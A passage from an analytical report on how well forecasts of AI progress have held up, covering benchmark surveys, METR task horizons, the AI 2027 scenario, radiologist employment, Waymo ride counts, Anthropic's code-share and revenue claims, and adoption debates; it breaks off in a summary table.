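The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
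|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. This is a much better record than in 2022, though the forecasts were made only a year ahead. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, but some people answered before AI Digest added o3's scores to the survey.

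The median forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI examined the reasons forecasters gave and found that many had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would bring more scrutiny. This second group may have been wrong only about what the companies would do, not about the technology.

The respondents were less accurate about matters other than test scores. OpenAI rated its models' dangers in four areas, and AI Digest asked whether each rating would rise. Three ratings rose, and the median respondent had given those rises probabilities of 60, 30 and 65 per cent. These three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent each time. OpenAI abolished the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could grade that forecast. Respondents expected three leading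 AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence for either group's date. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks have little to do with human-level AI.

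The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, which was more than twice the forecast for 2026 and came about five years earlier than expected.

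The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck alone could easily move the score by ten points. The developers also change the problems regularly, so later sets may be harder. The experts were too pessimistic, but this one score isn't enough to tell by how much.

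### Forecasting the length of tasks

An AI system's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes with a stated reliability. METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

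where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. These horizons give a b of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 89 per cent of ten-minute tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks, so the 50 per cent horizon is not the longest task a model can do.

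METR initially estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. They have since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. We can test both doubling times by projecting GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon forward nine months from August 2025 and comparing the results with the measurement METR published for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May 2026.

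| Rule | 80% horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 25 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months | 1 hour 1 minute |
| Doubling every four months | 1 hour 59 minutes |
| Measured | 3 hours 6 minutes |

All three rules give forecasts that are too low, but part of the gap comes from a change in measurement. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and added longer ones, which raised GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. If its 80 per cent horizon rose in the same proportion, the four-month rule's forecast is almost exactly right and the seven-month rule's is too low by half. A forecaster in August 2025 would still have had to choose between the two rates, and part of the evidence for the faster one arrived later, so the four-month rule's success partly reflects hindsight.

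In April and May 2026, when the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, so the experts' median matches METR's older trend, whether or not they reasoned that way. The faster rate would have given more than six hours.

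Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two forecasts. The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or under ten months even at the slower rate. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, or doubted that the trend would continue on longer tasks.

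*METR Time Horizons* expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to it, and that share can't keep growing as fast once it is large. So far, though, people who follow the field closely have also guessed too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says its author found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 well above his expectations and was surprised again by its successor, Opus 4.6.

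### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the same period in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A reader who returned to it in 2025 was struck by how much it had anticipated, including models that reason at length, a relative lull in 2024, and heavy investment in products built on language models that didn't quite work. The reader picked out these successes afterwards and did not count the failures, so they don't show how accurate the story was overall. Few of its claims are precise enough for a Brier score. Still, it described much of the technology's general course five years ahead, which the people forecasting test scores in 2021 failed to do even one year ahead.

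Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story was about right when it came out. If so, his success came partly from paying attention to a view that insiders already held and few others had noticed.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. Some of its numbers for 2025 were too high. That August, readers replying to tdo pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by the end of the month. The best score had risen from about 64 per cent when the scenario came out to 75 per cent, about half the predicted increase, and reached only 80.9 per cent by the end of the year. Another reader noted that one of the project's curves put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's measurements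 had not reached that level by May 2026.

The project's dates have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, it gave 2028 as a rough median for an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because new models had longer horizons, and the next update (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Changing an estimate when progress slows or speeds up is a response to evidence, but the new dates don't correct the scenario's numbers for 2025.

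The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research. In a survey published by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. This is a large acceleration, and it came sooner than most respondents probably expected. It doesn't settle the survey question, because benchmark scores and effective computing power are different measures and 2029 is still three years away.

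Commentators disagree about what this means for the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts events several months ahead of it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judges the scenario by data from OpenAI and Google on work their staff gave to AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. Both could be right, because a company may speed up its research by using AI for many short tasks without giving it any long ones.

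### Predictions that were too high

Unlike the contests, other reviews found that forecasters expected too much of AI. Each year jessicata, a user of the forum LessWrong, collects notable predictions about AI and grades those that have come due. Of eleven predictions about 2025, she judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false or mostly false. Eight of those nine were too optimistic, and the ninth, her own, was too pessimistic. One of the overestimates was a score of 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result was 37.2 per cent. Another was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within months.

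Some of the verdicts are debatable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", because she does not think the number of lines is a useful measure. A commenter replied that Amodei may have meant the number of lines, but agreed that the prediction was probably wrong.

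The investor-run *State of AI Report* has made about ten predictions a year since 2018 for the following twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent. Its writers grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for every verdict. They deliberately chose unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so a rate near one half may show skill, but we can't tell without probabilities for the predictions.

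In an earlier count that left out the latest year, predictions about research scored 63 per cent and those about investment 38 per cent, with half credit for partial hits. Only four predictions were about investment. The writers say their misses were mostly in timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss, but later developments overtook it.

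Overconfidence in forecasts can sometimes be detected before the results are known. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many required a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that whatever the answer turned out to be, at most half of the ranges would contain it, when nine in ten should. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it a passing fad.

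### Why the records point in different directions

Much of the disagreement comes from who makes the forecasts. Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute asked all their participants the same questions, including people with no strong view. jessicata collects predictions people volunteered in public, and she acknowledges that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions. Her count is therefore good evidence about well-known public predictions but poor evidence about what AI experts as a group expect.

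The subjects differ too. Only one of her eleven predictions named a score on a particular test. Several others were about human-level AI, jobs or serious accidents, so they required either capabilities far beyond a higher score or changes in the world that depend on much more than capability. In the AI Digest survey, the same people were fairly accurate about benchmarks but much less accurate about revenue and public opinion.

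Benchmarks are also a selected set of tasks. Researchers usually design a test so that current systems do badly on it, which leaves far more room for scores to rise than to fall. Companies then work on the tests that attract attention, and according to Epoch AI, some employees' job is to raise the score on SWE-bench. Resistance to altered pictures had less commercial appeal, and it was the only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks on which progress fell short of the forecast. A record of underestimated scores on popular tests therefore doesn't show that people underestimate every kind of AI progress.

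The evidence on trends and judgement is similarly mixed. Extending the trend would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and task horizons, but it would have missed the jump on MATH and was too low for revenue. *AI 2027* was wrong about 2025 because it assumed that growth would speed up sooner than it did. Most AI benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so forecasters have only a short record to extend.

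### When a test stops measuring

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Forecasting scores then becomes trivial, and flaws in the test start to matter. By the end of 2025, the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87 per cent of its 500 problems, so a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined to reach the forecast of 88 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, in which it found that at least 59 per cent of them, or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The forecast may have been too high partly because of these faulty tests.

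In June 2026, FrontierMath's maintainers corrected errors in 42 per cent of its problems. The near-perfect forecast of a 40 per cent score for 2025 was therefore accurate only for the faulty version of the test. The 2025 models would need to be graded again to show how well they really did.

METR has too few long tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Even with 31 tasks, a model's success rate on them has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. By February METR (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. As the set neared saturation, the results also depended more on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20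 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

In an independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation he tried. Such errors therefore matter less for forecasting the trend than for interpreting a particular horizon, such as three hours. He could not test the case in which METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

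Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth that forecasters extrapolated was easier to achieve than it looked. This doesn't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was already above two hours.

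METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models by reinforcement learning most easily when a computer can check the answers, as it can for most of the benchmarks in these forecasts. Forecasters who extend these benchmark scores are therefore predicting progress on work that is easy to check, which may be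 a poor guide to progress on other work.

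## Forecasts of AI in use: radiology, driverless cars, programming and revenue

Forecasters have also predicted how many hospitals, taxi passengers and software firms would use AI by a given date, and what would happen to the people already doing the work. Test scores don't measure these outcomes. In radiology and driverless cars, forecasters expected too much too soon, while Anthropic planned for less growth than it got.

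### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Townhall used this forecast as an argument against regulating AI. According to the longer quotation in Inside Story, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

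The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on the stage objected, including the two other leading AI researchers sitting beside Hinton. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was a capability forecast, that AI would read scans better than people by 2021 or perhaps 2026. The advice also relied on an effect forecast, that hospitals would then need few new radiologists. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, so the advice was good only if the jobs disappeared almost as soon as AI could read scans better than people.

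Hospitals hired more radiologists instead. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016, or growth of 5 per cent a year. The Mayo Clinic may not be typical, but pay suggests that radiologists are in demand elsewhere too. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by another 26 per cent over 30 years. That forecast, which has a very long lead time, implies growth of less than 1 per cent a year.

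In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his forecast had been too broad and that he had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his prediction, but not of his advice, which made sense only if analysing images was nearly the whole job. So far, he has also been wrong about the direction of employment. He now expects a radiologist and an AI system to interpret most images together, but gives no date.

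The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that AI software saves Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But she still examines the image. Eight years after Hinton's forecast, a doctor training in radiology wrote in The New Republic that deep learning could not do what a radiologist does.

Several things have to happen between a program that reads a scan well and a hospital that employs fewer radiologists:

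- The program must recognize everything a radiologist looks for, including rare diseases of which it has seen few examples.
- It must work just as well on other hospitals' scanners and patients.
- Regulators must approve it for use without a doctor, and someone must accept legal responsibility for what it misses.
- The hospital must stop having a radiologist check each image, because otherwise it saves little time.
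- Someone must take over the rest of the job, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

The Decoder similarly argues that cultural, organizational and legal obstacles would slow automation even if the technology were ready. A forecaster who considers each step separately will usually be less confident than one who considers only the first. If he gives each of the five steps a 70 per cent chance of happening within ten years, provided the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

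Even then, employment might not fall, because demand can grow. If reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves that, each scan takes 25 per cent less of her time. But if quicker and cheaper readings lead doctors to order a third more scans, the hospital needs the same number of radiologists as before.

Hinton's forecast may also have reduced the supply of radiologists. The doctor in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If many students did the same, radiologists became scarcer, which may have helped raise their pay.

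### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Brin's timing error was about three years if service in part of one city counts, and longer if he meant people in general. Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020, so Musk's forecast failed completely. We can't calculate its level error, because that would mean dividing by zero.

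It would also have been wrong to conclude in 2020 that driverless taxis would never succeed. The table shows Waymo’s paid rides per week. The first figure comes from Oh’s *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the others come from FutureSearch.

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
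| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

In a review of 2025, Waymo (2025) also wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) shows that the company still had this goal in February, when it was giving about 400,000 rides a week. To reach a million by December, rides had to grow by about 9 per cent a month. FutureSearch estimates that they had grown by about 5 per cent a month over the previous ten months, a rate that would have produced only 680,000 rides a week by December.

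The forecast will probably turn out too high, but it's hard to say by how much. Alphabet, Waymo's owner, gave no weekly ride count with its July and October results, and "over half a million" is only a minimum. FutureSearch points out that the distance the cars drove each week without a driver rose from 3.9 million miles in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. If weekly rides grew in proportion from 500,000, they had reached about 770,000 by then.

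That estimate may be too generous, because a taxi also drives to its next passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The same data show a record 1.53 million rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the estimates of 500,000 and 770,000 are about right, Waymo's forecast has a level error between 1.3 and 2.0.

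Regulators can also change the number of rides overnight. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another was filmed trying to get past police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but it stopped offering freeway rides in every city where it had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

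A company may therefore have cars that drive well almost all the time and still lose part of its market because of rare mistakes. Like Hinton, Brin and Musk each gave a single date for a whole process. For driverless cars, that process includes developing the technology, building the cars and getting permission from each state.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it "may be" writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, according to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

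The 90 per cent forecast had a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used a reading favourable to Amodei by considering only Anthropic. It counted merged code, which is code that has been added to the company's shared software. In October 2025, about seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI was writing around half of this code, though a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent.

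By this estimate the forecast was false, with a level error of about 1.8. Redwood Research interprets Amodei's words as a probability of around 65 per cent that it would happen within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. If the count included useful scripts that people run once and throw away, AI's share would be closer to 90 per cent. The verdict therefore depends partly on which code is counted, which Amodei did not specify.

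Amodei disagreed. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". When The Information asked Claude about the forecast, the response included a grade of F and a guess that AI was writing about 40 per cent of all code.

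Later claims were higher. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave an official figure of more than 80 per cent of merged code for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

| Date | AI's share | Code counted | Basis |
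|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 40% | all code anywhere | Claude's guess |
| September 2025 | 70–90% | code at Anthropic | Amodei's remark |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged code at Anthropic | outside estimate |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | code at Anthropic | Cherny's post |
| May 2026 | more than 80% | merged code at Anthropic | company report |

The official figure is lower than the one Cherny gave four months earlier. He may have counted different code or spoken loosely, but a company whose share had reached 100 per cent in January would be unlikely to describe it as "more than 80 per cent" in May. So we can't be sure that Amodei's forecast, measured by merged code, had come true even at Anthropic 14 months after he made it.

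A forecast of little change would have been no better, however. By Redwood Research's estimate, a forecast of 10 per cent for September 2025 would have missed by 40 points, as Amodei's did, and would have been too low by a factor of five. A rise from low single digits to more than 80 per cent in about 15 months is also very fast. There is less evidence for the rest of the industry. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast, which the blog's writer had saved for a year expecting to laugh at it, and concluded that 90 per cent of the lines written that day might well come from AI. This was also an impression rather than a count.

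In February 2026 Amodei discussed the forecast again in Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, a long podcast interview. He said that it had come true "at least at some places" but that it was "a very weak criterion". People had thought he meant that companies would need 90 per cent fewer software engineers. He now described a series of milestones, each much harder than the last:

1. AI writes 90 per cent of the lines of code.
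2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks engineers do today.
5. Companies need 90 per cent fewer engineers.

The 2025 transcript supports him on this point, since he said then that programmers would still have plenty to decide. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do within a job and how much it would be used there, but many people heard a forecast of its effect on the job itself.

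Amodei described these milestones after Patel questioned the value of counting lines. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run, already write all the lines of software in one sense, and asked how much more engineers get done. Amodei agreed that productivity was a different matter. If writing code takes 30 per cent of an engineer's week and AI does nine-tenths of it without taking any of her time, the same work takes her 73 per cent of a week, so she gets 1.37 times as much done. Redwood Research guessed that even a true 90 per cent share would less than double engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader of its article would have been surprised by anything less than a fourfold gain. Neither had measurements, and the wide gap between their guesses shows that the share of lines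 written by AI is a poor guide to output.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a more ambitious forecast, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of the work of software engineers. That period ends in January 2027. He again didn't say how to measure the result, so there could easily be another dispute like the one over the 90 per cent claim.

### Revenue

Anthropic, Amodei's company, has also underestimated demand for AI. At an event in May 2026, Amodei explained why it had too little computing power. The company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", he said, according to VentureBeat. That figure was for first-quarter growth in revenue and usage, converted to a yearly rate.

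Converting the growth to an annual rate makes it sound more extreme than it was. At 80-fold a year, revenue about triples in three months, because 80^(1/4) is about 3.0. The planned tenfold growth would have multiplied it by about 1.8, so Anthropic's revenue at the end of the quarter was about 1.7 times the planned level. Other figures are consistent with this. Amodei put annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported $30 billion in May. If growth had continued at the same rate for a full year, revenue would have reached eight times the planned level.

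A sensible company will plan capacity for less growth than its best guess, however, so its plan isn't quite a forecast. Amodei had told Patel in February why he would not buy enough computing power for the growth he thought possible. A company has to order it a year or two ahead. If it orders $1 trillion worth and revenue comes to only $800 billion, it goes bankrupt, whereas if it orders too little, it just turns customers away. In a fuller version of his May remark, in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he says the plans covered anything from slight growth to tenfold growth.

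He made his real forecast in the February interview, where he guessed that revenue growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then grown about tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Growth sped up in the first quarter of 2026 instead. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated AI companies' revenue, and mobile phone forecasts were too low for twenty years. In each case, forecasters had seen very fast growth and expected it to slow.

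### A sceptic's record

Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry, has been expecting much worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked Zitron's forecasts against what happened and found them generally wrong.

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He said that Meta, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' financial accounts.

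| Revenue growth | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

None of them looks like a dying company. Zitron was describing the state of the companies in 2024, and he was wrong about that, even though he gave no date for Meta's death and it could still come.

Zitron was just as sure about smaller matters. When Google set a target of 500 million users for its AI system Gemini by the end of the year, he said it was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also saw no realistic buyer for the programming company Cursor, which then sold for $60 billion. On capabilities, a forum comment by simianwords quotes him writing in 2024 that he saw no signs that the design behind today's language models could do significantly more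 than it already did.

To choose which forecasts to grade, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the original posts, and dropped any that were untestable. Other critics had said Zitron wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu did not count this as a failure, because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

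Luu left that prediction out of the count because a company that spends more than it earns nearly always has to do one or the other. Such safe statements can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a forecaster makes 99 of them at 99.9 per cent confidence and is right every time, then gives 99.9 per cent to one bold claim that fails. The average Brier score is about 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, even though the forecaster was wrong about the one claim people cared about.

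Luu expects his post to contain errors, and he wrote it after seeing someone else mock Zitron's record. The post covers only Zitron, whom Luu picked because people cite him so often, so it doesn't show how well sceptics forecast in general. But Luu also graded Ray Kurzweil, at 7 per cent, and he sees the same fault in both men. Kurzweil kept predicting that progress was about to become extremely fast, while Zitron kept predicting that it was about to stop. Both used numbers that looked persuasive until someone checked them, and both made new predictions of the same kind when the old ones failed.

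### The share of firms and the price of a task

AI use has spread among American businesses much more slowly than Anthropic's sales growth would suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. About 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023. By the middle of 2025 the share was about 9 per cent, roughly two and a half times as high. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about a hundredfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

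Anthropic's revenue can grow quickly even when few firms report using AI, because revenue depends on how much each customer spends as well as on how many there are. In the survey, a shop that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a software company that has AI write most of its code. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from taking business from its rivals. Forecasters of adoption therefore have to specify whether they mean the number of users or the amount they use. Someone who predicted "rapid adoption" in 2023 was right about spending, but a sceptic could point out that nine in ten firms reported no use.

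AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, but customers care about the price of a finished task. Amodei said in March 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of AI was falling to a quarter each year. He was describing a trend and gave no date or price, so his statement can't be graded as a forecast. The trend also doesn't mean that customers' bills will fall, because newer systems often use far more tokens on a task to plan, try things and check their results. If the price of a token falls to a quarter and the system uses ten times as many, the task costs two and a half times as much.

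### Does adoption take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for disappointments like Hinton's. They argue that progress in AI methods, the building of useful products and the adoption of those products each happen at their own speed. Adoption is the slowest, because people, firms and laws have to change. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took about forty years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around many small motors.

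Radiology and driverless cars fit this argument well. A mistake in either can kill someone, so regulators, insurers and hospitals are cautious. Fourteen years after Brin's forecast, Waymo operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, but most Americans still can't take a driverless taxi where they live.

Programming is the best evidence against the view that AI will take decades to spread. At Anthropic, AI went from writing almost none of the merged code to writing most of it in little more than a year. Amodei says that large banks and drug companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than such firms usually adopt new technology, although lawyers have to approve it and someone has to set up security permissions. He says these firms are months behind start-ups. He sells the product, so we should discount his description of its customers,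 but the growth in revenue shows that customers are buying it.

However, programmers can adopt new tools more easily than most workers. They can try a tool without a regulator's approval and run the code to see whether it works. Unlike the Picturephone, the tool is useful to one person even if nobody else has it. Few other occupations have all these advantages. Anthropic is also not a typical firm, since it makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it as much as possible.

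Patel has a different objection, which applies to every occupation. He suspects that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models can't yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, and they pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide. An AI that could replace an employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. If he is right, companies will adopt AI soon after it becomes capable enough.

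Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a new employee, unlike an AI, fits into a job, a chain of responsibility and a body of law that already exist for people. A hospital knows who is liable when a radiologist misses a tumour. This answer is convincing for medicine and driving, but weaker for low-stakes office work, where a company can freely change its own rules.

Revenue can't yet show whether they are right, because their claim is about the whole economy, and Anthropic's $30 billion a year is only about 0.1 per cent of US GDP. But in February Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how the AI industry could fail to bring in trillions of dollars a year before 2030. If that forecast came true, it would be strong evidence against their claim.

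## What a record of error implies for long-range forecasts of AI

The table lists two forecasts from each of the six cases: paid music, telephones, energy, dates for human-level AI, AI test scores and AI in use.

| Case | Forecast | Kind | Lead time | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Jupiter: US subscription revenue in 2006 | Adoption | 5 years | Too high by a factor of 4.8 | Limited rights, no smartphones |
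| Music | Jobs: people won't subscribe | Adoption | Not stated | Right in 2006, wrong by 2025 | Judged by the services of 2003 |
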